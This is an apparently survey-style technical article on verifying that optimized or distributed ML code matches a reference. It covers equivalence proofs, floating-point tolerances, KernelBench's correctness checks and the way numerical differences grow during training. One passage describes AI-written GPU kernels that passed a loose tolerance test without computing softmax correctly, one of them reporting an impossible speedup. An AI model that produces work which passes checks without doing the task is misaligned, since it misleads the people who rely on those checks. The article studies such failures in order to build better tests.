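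Formulas for an entire model would be too large for the solver to handle, so TrainVerify divides the two graphs into matching stages. At each stage, it assumes that the incoming tensors agree, then proves that the outgoing tensors agree. The proof is complete only if every stage passes.

Each stage can still contain millions of variables, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors to reduce that number. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the output follows the same formula with different inputs, so most entries add nothing to the proof. The inner dimension, over which the products are summed, must stay at least 2, because otherwise there would be no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that for operations with this regular structure, if the output entries whose indices are all 0 or 1 are equal, then the outputs are equal at full size. For sums, their proof assumes that order and grouping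 don't matter, which again holds only without rounding.

### Two frameworks for one model

The two graphs are harder to match when different teams wrote the programs. Hugging Face's Transformers library provides widely used reference versions of language models, while vLLM has its own faster versions. Even a simple layer of GPT-2 uses different operations in each, with the weight matrix transposed. Writing rules by hand for every such difference would take a lot of work.

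*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) uses a tool called Emerge to find the rules. Emerge runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate tensors with nearly equal values. Such a match is only evidence that two computations are equal, so Emerge proposes a general rule that would explain it. Under one rule it found, cutting a tensor into pieces of width 512 is equivalent to cutting it into three equal pieces, provided the tensor is 3 × 512 wide.

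Emerge proves rules with an SMT solver where it can. Fused attention kernels are too opaque for the solver, so Emerge tests rules about them on random inputs. Of the 86 rules it used for five models (counting repeats), the solver proved 64 and the other 22 passed only random tests. Zhan and colleagues say Emerge confirmed "full functional equivalence" for all five models, but an argument that depends on a rule that was only tested does not prove equality in exact arithmetic.

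| Work | What it compares | Models and time | Known bugs found | New faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulkifli and colleagues, with Scalify | Inference on one device and on 32 cores | Llama-3.1: 48 seconds (8B) to 2 min 37 s (405B); Mixtral: 1 min 52 s (8x7B) and 3 min 1 s (8x22B) | 17 of 19 | 5 bugs in Amazon's frameworks |
| Lu and colleagues, with TrainVerify | A training step on one device and on up to 8,192 GPUs | Llama 3: 0.2 hours (8B) to 8 hours (405B); DeepSeek-V3: 0.4 hours (16B) to 9 hours (671B) | 14 of 14 | 3 kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler |
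| Zhan and colleagues, with Emerge | Inference in Transformers and in vLLM | 11 seconds (GPT-2) to 350 seconds (Mistral 12B); also Qwen, Llama and Phi | 10 of 13 | 8 issues in the two frameworks |

The times in the table do not show which method is faster, because the tasks and machines differ. Scalify ran on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, and TrainVerify on a 32-core server with 1.34 TB. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days for Llama-3.1-405B, but Lu and colleagues measured eight hours for the 405B Llama 3 model.

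Several of the new faults would be easy to miss in ordinary use. In nnScaler, the training framework that TrainVerify builds on, some plans divided a text among devices but did not divide the corresponding position information, so each device treated its piece as the start of a text. Emerge found that the fast attention code for GPT-2 ignored a setting that controls how the model scales its attention scores. The mistake had no visible effect with the default setting.

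### What the proofs take for granted

Like bitwise tests, all three tools miss mistakes that both versions share. They also rely on correct descriptions of the operations. Zulkifli and colleagues wrote Scalify's 25 general rules by hand, with about 6,500 lines of supporting code, and Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operations to work with symbols. An error in any of these could lead a tool to prove two versions equivalent when they are not.

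The graph must also match the program that runs. Scalify missed two of the 19 known bugs because they arose outside the part of the process that produces the graph. Emerge covers only the branches that its test inputs trigger, and two of its three misses were in other branches. TrainVerify sometimes checks a deliberately altered graph. For example, DeepSeek-V3 reduces communication by restricting which machines a token's data can go to. This changes the function, so users can have TrainVerify replace the restricted version with the unrestricted one before it compares the graphs. A successful proof then doesn't cover the restriction.

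These proofs assume that the compiler, communication library and kernels below the graph are correct, so a proof about matrix multiplication does not show that a particular kernel multiplies matrices correctly. TrainVerify also does not cover memory management errors, such as updating only the bf16 copy of the weights when there is also a higher-precision copy. Zulkifli and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that developers can rule out software bugs if a verified model performs badly. Their own list of limitations includes data races and other faults that never appear in the graph.

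### Properties that disappear with rounding

Even if all these assumptions hold, the program that runs still rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In fp32, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The drop comes from adding 1 in the denominator. Fp32 numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so the denominator rounds up and grows by 0.00000381, while the numerator grows by only 0.00000286.

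Rounding can have a much larger effect in a network designed to exploit it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) examines verifiers that prove, for example, that all inputs close to a given image receive the same label. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. These verifiers are sound for the network as a function of real numbers, and many account for rounding in their own calculations. But the deployed network adds numbers in its own order and precision, so its output can fall outside the range the verifier proved. The paper presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks.

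A simplified example shows why the same problem affects proofs of equivalence. Let s = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, and let f and g be two unrelated networks. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so a third network that computes s·f(x) + (1 − s)·g(x) equals f for every input, and a correct proof would confirm this. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. A program that adds from left to right therefore gets s = 0, and the third network returns g(x). Ordinary rewrites are unlikely to replace one network with another in this way, but an exact-arithmetic proof doesn't limit their rounding error either, so engineers need a separate tolerance check.

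The tools for verifying code with its rounding included are not yet ready for large models. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small problems, the largest involving a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers reached the correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

### An identity that was false

Some equivalences that engineers rely on are false even in exact arithmetic. One example involves gradient accumulation, a way of training with a batch too large to fit into memory. The program divides the batch into micro-batches, processes them one after another, and adds up their gradients before it changes the weights. A batch of 32 texts can become four micro-batches of eight, and many engineers assumed the result would be the same as processing all 32 at once.

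It depends on how the program averages the loss. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. Many programs averaged the two means:

```
average of the two means:  (4 + 2) / 2               = 3.0
mean over all tokens:      (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100   = 2.2
```

The first formula gives each token in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/180, when all should have 1/100. The gradients have the same wrong weights, so tokens in short micro-batches influence training too much, and higher precision would not correct this.

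The two formulas agree whenever the micro-batches have equal numbers of tokens that count toward the loss, so a test or proof limited to that case would not detect the problem. Tensor shapes don't reveal it either, because programs usually pad short texts to a common length and leave the padding out of the loss. Two micro-batches of the same shape can therefore have different numbers of counted tokens.

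Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, traced the problem to the denominator by removing the division, after which the loss curves with and without accumulation matched. The correct method is to count the tokens in all the micro-batches first and divide each micro-batch's total loss by that number. In the example, this gives 40/100 + 180/100 = 2.2. The Reddit user danielhanchen (2024) wrote on 21 October that most training programs had calculated gradient accumulation incorrectly.

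According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a custom loss function must accept the total number of tokens as an argument to use the corrected formula. Otherwise, the training program still divides by the number of accumulation steps. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* describes a different scaling error that arose later in the training library DeepSpeed. When a loss combined a pass through DeepSpeed's wrapper with a pass directly through the model, the library divided only the wrapped pass's gradient by the number of steps. With four steps, the direct pass's gradient was four times too large.

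## Agreement within a numerical tolerance

Because most rewrites for speed change the rounding, engineers usually run the new program and the reference on the same inputs and check that the outputs are close. The usual test in Python is a function called allclose. PyTorch's *torch.allclose* accepts an output x against a reference y if every pair of entries satisfies

```
|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|
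```

The absolute tolerance atol allows a fixed difference, and the relative tolerance rtol adds a fraction of the reference value's magnitude. If both are 0.01, the allowed difference is 1.01 for a reference value of 100. For a reference value of 0.001, it is just over 0.01, about ten times the value itself.

The order of the two arguments matters because only the second scales the tolerance. With atol = 0 and rtol = 0.1, an output of 9 passes against a reference of 10, which allows a difference of 1, but an output of 10 fails against a reference of 9, which allows only 0.9. NumPy's version of the test uses the same formula, and its default atol is unsuitable for reference values smaller than 1, according to its documentation. With NumPy's default settings, 1e-9 and 2e-9 count as close although one is twice the other.

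### Absolute, relative and last-place error

If x is the computed value and y is the correct one, the absolute error is |x − y| and the relative error is |x − y| divided by |y|. An absolute error of 0.001 matters much more if the correct value is 0.002 than if it is 1,000. Relative error accounts for this but stops being useful near zero. If large terms cancel and the correct total is exactly 0, even a harmless rounding error gives an infinite relative error. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports a similar problem. The checking program calculated relative errors with a floor of only 1e-12, and three correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

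Last-place error measures error in steps of the number format. drisspg (2025) gives the example of storing π with three decimal digits, as 3.14. The last digit is worth 0.01 and the error is 0.00159, so the error is 0.159 units in the last place, or ULPs. Rounding to the nearest representable number gives an error of at most half a unit. The unit grows with the number, so last-place error is a form of relative error, and it too can be large near zero even when the absolute difference is tiny. About 870 million fp32 numbers lie between 0 and 1e-7.

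### How large rounding errors get

Suppose a program adds n terms one after another. Each addition multiplies the running total by a factor 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size, and u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6e-8) for fp32. The first term goes through n − 1 additions, so it enters the total multiplied by n − 1 such factors. A product of k factors differs from 1 by at most γₖ = ku/(1 − ku), provided ku is less than 1. This gives the standard worst-case bound for the computed sum ŝ and the true sum s:

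```
|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)
```

For 4,096 terms in fp32, γₙ₋₁ is about 2.4e-4. The error gets that large only if nearly every addition rounds by the maximum amount in the same direction. In practice, some additions round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel and their total grows roughly with √n instead of n. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound based on this behaviour. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, a bound of about 4u√n holds in place of γₙ₋₁ with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms this is about 1.5e-5, a sixteenth of the worst case. However, real rounding errors need not be independent, so the smaller bound is not a guarantee.

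Both bounds depend on the sizes of the terms, not the size of the total, so a sum whose terms mostly cancel can have an error larger than its result. The bounds also quickly become useless at low precision. In bf16, u is 1/256, and the worst-case bound does not apply to sums of more than 256 terms. This is one reason kernels with bf16 inputs usually keep the running total in fp32.

*MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correct GPU results differ from an fp32 calculation on a CPU. The table gives the range of the largest error per run over 30 runs.

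| Correct computation | fp32 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 128 × 1,024 | 4e-9 to 7e-9 | 0 to 3e-5 |
| Matrix product, 1,024 × 1,024, inputs with standard deviation 0.01 | 2.0e-8 to 2.6e-8 | 3.1e-5 to 6.1e-5 |
| The same with standard deviation 1 | 2.0e-4 to 2.7e-4 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| The same with inputs spread evenly between −100 and 100 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

If all the inputs of a matrix multiplication become 100 times larger, every product and its rounding error become 10,000 times larger, which is the ratio between the fp32 errors in the second and third rows. In the third row, the largest entries of the result exceed 128, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1 apart. Rounding these entries to bf16 can therefore introduce the error of 0.5 shown in the table, even if the calculation is perfect. An absolute tolerance that suits one row of the table would reject correct results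 in another row or accept almost any result there.

### A softmax test that zeros can pass

KernelBench is a widely used benchmark for GPU kernels written by language models. Its correctness check runs a kernel on five random inputs of one fixed shape and compares the outputs with PyTorch's. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the check sets both atol and rtol to 1e-4 for fp32 and to 1e-2 for fp16 and bf16.

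One of its problems is a softmax over rows of 393,216 entries. Each row of outputs adds up to 1, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 2.5e-6. A tensor of zeros is therefore wrong by that much per entry on average. It passes the bf16 check, which allows an error 4,000 times as large, and also the fp32 check. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros would pass 4 of the first 60 problems in bf16 and 2 in fp32.

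Two AI-written kernels in the team's own results passed the bf16 check without computing the softmax. One applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 entries, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs were 384 times too large, but at about 0.001 they were still below the tolerance. Its recorded speedup was 1.741×, and the team considered the kernel their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. The team investigated it only because its recorded speedup of 283× was physically impossible. KernelBench's separate check for cheating looks for calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any.

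Agarwal and colleagues propose tests that do not depend on the scale of the output. The most general one divides the overall size of the error by the overall size of the reference and requires the result to be below 2%. A tensor of zeros has an error of 100% by this measure. They also compare how much of the output each program writes, and check known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. They write that any of these tests would have caught both kernels, but comparing the amount written would have missed the first kernel, which filled its whole output.

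The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, had already dealt with related problems. Its *KernelBench v0.1* reports that the evaluation group METR had excluded 43 tasks for reasons that included outputs as small as the tolerance of 1e-2. The lab repaired many tasks, but it also enlarged the tensors in the simpler ones to make timing more reliable. Lengthening the rows of a softmax makes its outputs smaller, so an absolute tolerance becomes looser relative to them.

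### Which inputs to test and how strictly

Even with a suitable tolerance, a test misses faults that its inputs never trigger. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 15 correct kernels and 9 faulty ones on varied shapes and two number formats, comparing their outputs with a 64-bit reference under a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and format. The tests caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With one more correct kernel and one more faulty one, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

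Sarkar planted the faults, modelling them on mistakes that language models are known to make, so the study doesn't measure how often real AI-written kernels are wrong. One faulty softmax kernel gives wrong results only for some input shapes. GPU kernels often work on blocks whose length is a power of two and pad shorter rows to fit. A softmax kernel should pad with minus infinity, because e to that power is 0, but the faulty one pads with 0, and e⁰ is 1. For a row of three zeros padded to four entries, each output should be 1/3, but the kernel gives 1/4. A row of 256 entries needs no padding and comes out right. The kernel failed none of 10 tests with regular shapes and 6 of 10 with awkward ones.

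Sarkar also reports that all nine faulty kernels passed a test at one fixed shape. For some of them, this is hard to reconcile with the usual tolerances. One kernel omits a factor of 0.5 from the activation function GELU, so it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. That error is far larger than a tolerance of 0.01 allows. The study is therefore stronger evidence that varied tests catch faults than that ordinary tests miss them.

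Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 real AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted. Their verifier tests each kernel on very large and very small inputs, new shapes and other number formats, and checks whether repeated runs give identical bits. Where it needs a tolerance for a sum of N terms, it uses about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where ε is the precision of the format. This tolerance has the same form as the probabilistic bound above and needs no earlier measurements of the operation.

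In the audit, 39.5% of the kernels failed a check that involves no tolerance. Most of these failures concern NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) and infinity. If the input contains such values, PyTorch's output usually does too, but many of the kernels returned an ordinary number. For example, CUDA's standard maximum function ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number, so a ReLU written as max(x, 0) turns NaN into 0. Without this check, the share of failing kernels drops to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that the failures matter because the kernels are supposed to replace PyTorch modules exactly, and because a NaN is often the first visible sign of a fault during training, although someone who never expects a NaN may consider the behaviour harmless.

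The same audit provides the best evidence on whether inputs or thresholds matter more, and Shah and Shrestha conclude that the gap between KernelBench's test and the verifier comes mainly from what the test checks and "only secondarily" from the threshold. KernelBench's test has a tolerance of 1e-2, and 1,487 kernels passed it but failed the verifier, while only 14 did the reverse. Tightening the fp32 tolerance a hundredfold, to 1e-4, reduced the 1,487 only to 1,263, or by about 15%. Some of the disagreements are debatable, however. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 by hand and judged 16 kernels plainly broken, 8 wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the test. In a second collection, of 213 CUDA kernels, 20.2% failed for reasons other than precision, mostly because they did not work at new shapes, and only one gave wrong values on the varied inputs.

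*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) supports the use of tighter tolerances. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. Many hand-picked tolerances were far looser. The one for attention in fp16 was 0.05, or 2,184 times the calibrated value. The calibrated tolerances detected planted faults in 82.4% of test cases, up from 73.2%, but false alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 cases with correct kernels. The measurements come from one type of GPU, and Sarkar did not test the tolerances on separate runs, so the false alarm rate could be higher on other GPUs or in new runs.

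Some faults can be detected only with both a strict tolerance and varied inputs. Sarkar had suggested tighter tolerances for faults like the missing factor in GELU, and better shapes for faults like the wrong padding. But in the calibration results, tighter tolerances made no difference to the GELU fault, which the test already caught in 96% of fp16 cases. They helped most with the padding fault, raising detection in one fp16 kernel from 28% to 66%. For example, if the faulty kernel pads a row of 1,025 zeros to 2,048 entries, each output is 1/2,048 instead of 1/1,025, an error of about 0.0005. This error is within the original tolerance of 0.02 but exceeds the calibrated tolerance of 0.000023. With a row of 256, the output is correct, so no tolerance can reveal the fault.

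### Setting a tolerance by number format

The simplest method is to choose one tolerance for each number format. PyTorch's testing function assert_close has a default rtol of 0.001 for fp16, 0.016 for bf16 and 1.3e-6 for fp32, with an atol of 1e-5 for all three. Rounding a number to fp32 can cause a relative error of about 6e-8. drisspg compared each default rtol with the rounding error of its format and found that it was 2 times as large for fp16, 4.1 times for bf16 and 21.8 times for fp32, but could not find a derivation for the exact values.

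These defaults are useful for operations that round only a few times per entry, but a correctly computed long sum can exceed them. In the 1,024 × 1,024 multiplication with inputs of standard deviation 1, Yoo and colleagues measured an average fp32 error of 1.3e-5. PyTorch's default allows an error of only about 1e-5 where the correct entry is close to zero, so a correct kernel can fail.

### Calibrating each stage

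Yoo and colleagues developed MKEvolve, a system in which AI agents divide a PyTorch model into parts and write a kernel for each. In a side experiment, they tested whether it helps to check every intermediate result instead of only the final output. They planted five faults in an attention block and six in a feed-forward block, the other main part of a transformer layer. They set each operation's tolerance to the largest error in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations.

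In bf16, a single threshold on the final output worked poorly. For attention, an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected all 20 correct outputs, while 0.01 accepted them but missed two of the five faults in every run. For the feed-forward block, even 0.01 rejected every correct output. Only 0.1 was usable, and it detected a fault in 65 of 120 runs. Checking each stage increased detection to 100 of 120 runs for the feed-forward block and from 60 to 72 of 100 for attention, without rejecting any correct output.

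Later operations can shrink an error until it can't be distinguished from ordinary rounding differences. One planted fault replaced GELU with a common approximation. Immediately after the activation, the smallest error with the fault was 0.016 larger than the largest error without it, so a tolerance between the two separated the cases perfectly. At the end of the block, the two ranges of error overlapped, so no tolerance could have separated them.

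Stage checks still need suitable inputs. One attention fault was omitting the usual subtraction of the largest score before taking exponentials. The omission doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, and with moderate scores it barely changes the rounding, so the stage check found it in only 12 of 20 bf16 runs. A score of 100 would expose it, because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for fp32 or bf16. Both methods also missed a multiplication that kept its running total in bf16.

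In fp32, the two methods performed almost equally well, and the stage checks rejected one of 20 correct feed-forward outputs. MKEvolve's main experiments use fp32, so they keep KernelBench's fixed tolerance of 1e-4.

### Combining bounds with measurements

TAO, the system by Yao and colleagues, is designed for customers who pay an outside provider to run an open model. The provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model or lower precision. Even if the provider is honest, a customer who reruns the model on a different type of GPU would get slightly different numbers, so TAO allows a tolerance for each operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax.

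Each operator has two tolerances. One is a theoretical bound, which TAO calculates from the operator's actual inputs in the way described above for sums. For the other, the team ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and measured how much each operator's outputs differed between GPUs. They took percentiles of these differences, such as the median and the 99th, and set the tolerance at each percentile to three times the highest value seen. Because each percentile has its own limit, a provider can't shift every entry by an amount that normally occurs only in the worst few.

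Before any dispute, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the list of operators. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The provider then publishes a hash that covers the input and the output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands. A dispute proceeds as follows:

1. A challenger reruns the model and finds a difference larger than the measured thresholds allow.
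2. The provider cuts the sequence of operators into pieces and publishes hashes of what goes into and comes out of each piece.
3. The challenger picks the first piece whose output exceeds the thresholds, and thereby accepts everything before it, including the inputs to that piece.
4. The two sides repeat the last two steps within that piece until a single operator remains.
5. If the provider's output for this operator lies outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee recomputes the operator and votes according to the measured thresholds.

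The losing side forfeits a deposit. The team tested four models with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 operators each. When each round split the sequence in two, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass.

The theoretical bound requires no trust in a committee, but it is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the errors measured in the two transformer language models tested. To find out whether a dishonest provider could exploit this gap, Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's answer by altering intermediate results within the tolerances. With worst-case bounds, the attack succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, an older language model, when the target answer was among the closest alternatives. With the √n bounds, it never succeeded on BERT-large but succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. With the measured thresholds,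 it never succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model, and no honest run in a sample of 1,000 inputs led to a dispute. The measured thresholds cover only the hardware and software that the team calibrated, so a new GPU or library can require new measurements. They also require an honest majority on the committee.

### From one operation to a deep network

A pass shows that the outputs of one operation were close to the reference on the tested inputs, in the tested shapes and number formats. In a complete network, every operation after the first also receives inputs that differ slightly from those in the reference run. Suppose each layer's new kernel stays within τ of the reference when both get the same input, and suppose the layer can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of at most L. The difference eₖ after layer k then satisfies

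```
eₖ ≤ L · eₖ₋₁ + τ
```

If each of 50 layers matches its counterpart to within τ = 0.001 and multiplies differences in its input by at most L, the final difference is at most 0.005 for L = 0.8, 0.05 for L = 1, and about 45 for L = 1.2. Passing allclose at all 50 layers can therefore guarantee close agreement or almost nothing, depending on L, which allclose does not measure. These limits also assume that the tolerance holds for the slightly altered inputs that later layers receive, which a test on other inputs doesn't guarantee.

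Yoo and colleagues note that one can derive a limit for the whole network from the tolerances and sensitivities of its parts. But a close final output can hide a faulty stage, as the GELU example shows. Yao and colleagues consider such limits impractical for deep networks and do not carry their bounds from one operator to the next. Their measurements suggest that ordinary rounding causes much less error than these limits allow. In three models, the average difference between GPUs was typically 1e-6 to 1e-5 and did not grow steadily with depth. However, those programs were correct, and their rounding errors partly cancelled. A kernel with a small consistent bias could pass the same tolerance at every layer and still push the final output in one direction.

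The formula also fails when a network makes a discrete choice, such as the next token, because no finite L describes a jump. TAO therefore lets the parties agree on a tie-break rule in advance. For training steps, engineers often compare differences with a measured noise floor instead of a fixed tolerance.

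## What small numerical differences do to training

A forward pass uses fixed weights, so a rounding difference goes through the network once. In training, each step changes the weights that the next step uses to compute its gradient. A difference in one step therefore carries over to the next, where it can grow or shrink. Two programs may agree closely on any single step when they start it from the same weights, yet finish training with very different weights.

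Suppose a network has a single weight w, and each step replaces it with w − η·g(w), where g is the gradient and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If two runs differ by a small amount d, their gradients differ by about h·d, where h is the curvature of the loss. After the step, the runs differ by about

```
(1 − η·h) · d
```

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of h = 1, the loss curves upwards like a bowl and the difference shrinks by 10% per step. If h = −1, the loss curves downwards like the top of a hill and the difference grows by 10% per step, so 200 steps would turn a difference of 1e-8 into about 2. Real networks have many weights and their curvature changes during training, so the formula shows only how growth can happen.

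### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-14, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They fixed every source of randomness so that training repeated exactly. Then they changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount fp32 allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained again.

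After one pass through the training data, the accuracies of the two networks were 0.18 percentage points apart. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42. By the end of training, the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but this did not mean that the networks were the same. The experimenters repeated the one-bit change in 100 runs, with a random weight each time, and compared the results with other sources of variation:

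| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Only the nondeterminism of cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All the initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| All sources of randomness | 0.26 | 10.7% |

cuDNN is NVIDIA's library of neural network operations. In one test, its nondeterminism changed the output of an operation by 0.003%, yet over a whole training run it had about as much effect as starting from entirely new random weights. The pattern was similar for a larger network on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, and for a small language model. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the one-bit change had a weaker effect, with 0.30% disagreement against 0.56% for all sources together.

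In linear models, the one-bit change did not alter any test predictions, because their loss is convex and small differences do not grow at a suitable learning rate. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable again.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when in training a small change matters. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, perturbed the copy, and trained both further on the same data in the same order. They then gradually blended one network's final weights into the other's and measured how far the loss rose along the way. If this rise, called the "barrier", is high, the two networks have settled in different valleys of the loss.

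For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, perturbing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier. Perturbations of the same size had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. After half of training, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the networks probably computed different functions. The distance between the two networks' weights did not grow exponentially, although it would under the formula above with a constant negative h.

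Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones, but more pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, the version of the language model BERT with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

Summers and Dinneen had reported that the start of training was not especially sensitive. When they kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. The two results are compatible, because these runs received different random data for the rest of training, which disturbs them far more than a single small change. Kwok and colleagues also note that networks without a barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples. A rewritten kernel rounds differently at every step, so when a network is trained from scratch, the differences begin in the most sensitive period.

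### What this means for comparing finished models

A rewrite that is correct but not bitwise identical will usually produce a trained model that has different weights and gives different answers to some inputs. These differences are therefore not evidence of a fault. A difference in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because accuracy varies between correct runs.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much accuracy varies between seeds by training ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds for each of four training lengths. With the longest training, the average accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points, but the best and worst seeds were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than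 average on the other, so their advantage came almost entirely from suiting the particular images in the first half.

The reason is that the networks made nearly independent mistakes. For example, 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two events are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of the networks should get both right, and 21.8% did. If every image is such an independent coin toss with its own error rate εᵢ, the variance of the accuracy on n images is

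```
(1/n²) · (ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ))
```

The rule predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on new images from the same source is 20 times smaller, a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. The rule fails for short training runs, for unstable fine-tuning of the larger BERT model, and when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

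With this much variation between runs, detecting a small loss of accuracy takes many runs. Suppose a faulty kernel lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points per run, the difference between the averages of n runs of each version has a standard error of 0.15 · √(2/n). Reducing this to 0.05 points, half the loss, takes 18 runs of each version. A larger test set would also help, since most of the variation comes from the limited number of images. Few teams can train a large language model even twice for such a test, and similar accuracies would still not rule out a fault with a smaller effect.

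### Checking a single step

Comparing just one training step takes less compute, and the differences have not yet had time to grow. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a distributed training program with a trusted single-device version. It starts both from the same weights and data, then compares their internal tensors, gradients and updated weights. Unlike TrainVerify's proofs, this test runs the actual kernels, so it must tell faults apart from rounding differences.

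TTrace measures how much rounding error to expect by running the trusted version twice. In the second run, it adds random changes to the input about as large as the machine epsilon, the relative rounding error of the number format. The difference between the two runs in each tensor shows how much the network has magnified a rounding-sized change by that point, and TTrace uses it to set that tensor's threshold. Jiang and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions about the layers, that the expected relative error of a transformer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The magnification factor L from the previous section is close to 1 for each layer, but the proof of this covers only newly initialized transformer layers.

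In tests with 128 layers in bf16, rounding errors stayed near the machine epsilon, while two real bugs caused errors about 100 times as large. One of these bugs made the program look up the wrong word embeddings when several GPUs shared the embedding table. The loss curves would have taken 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%, but TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. To locate a bug, TTrace gives each part of the two programs it compares the same input, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next. It detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in NVIDIA's training software.

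Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check training before long runs. Its step check takes the first layers of a released model with their real weights, enough to include every type of layer. It then runs one step in the training framework with one setting changed from the standard recipe, for example the way the GPUs divide the work. The reference is the model's own published code, which runs the same step in fp32 on an ordinary processor, one document at a time. For each layer group, such as attention or the experts, the check computes the relative error of the gradient g:

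```
s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖
```

Here ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The check compares s with two noise floors. The run-to-run floor F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and the precision floor F₂ is its value between a bf16 run and an fp32 run of the reference. A layer group fails if

```
s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)
```

If F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01, for instance, the limit is 0.04. One fault in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the gradient for a set of normalization weights etimes its correct size, because the program summed it across eight GPUs twice. For these weights alone, s is 7. But s is computed over the whole layer group, so if the affected weights contributed only 0.5% of the group's gradient norm, the group's s would be 0.035 and the fault would pass under the 0.04 limit.

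Wen and colleagues examined the results for three models in three frameworks. In runs without a known defect, the error never exceeded 3.44 times the larger noise floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times the floor. The first figure is evidence that the limit of 4 avoids false alarms, although the margin is narrow. The second is weak evidence about missed faults, because it leaves out defects too small to fail the check. Any step that fails must have a value of at least 4. The limit also loosens if the recipe varies a lot between runs, even if a fault causes that variation.

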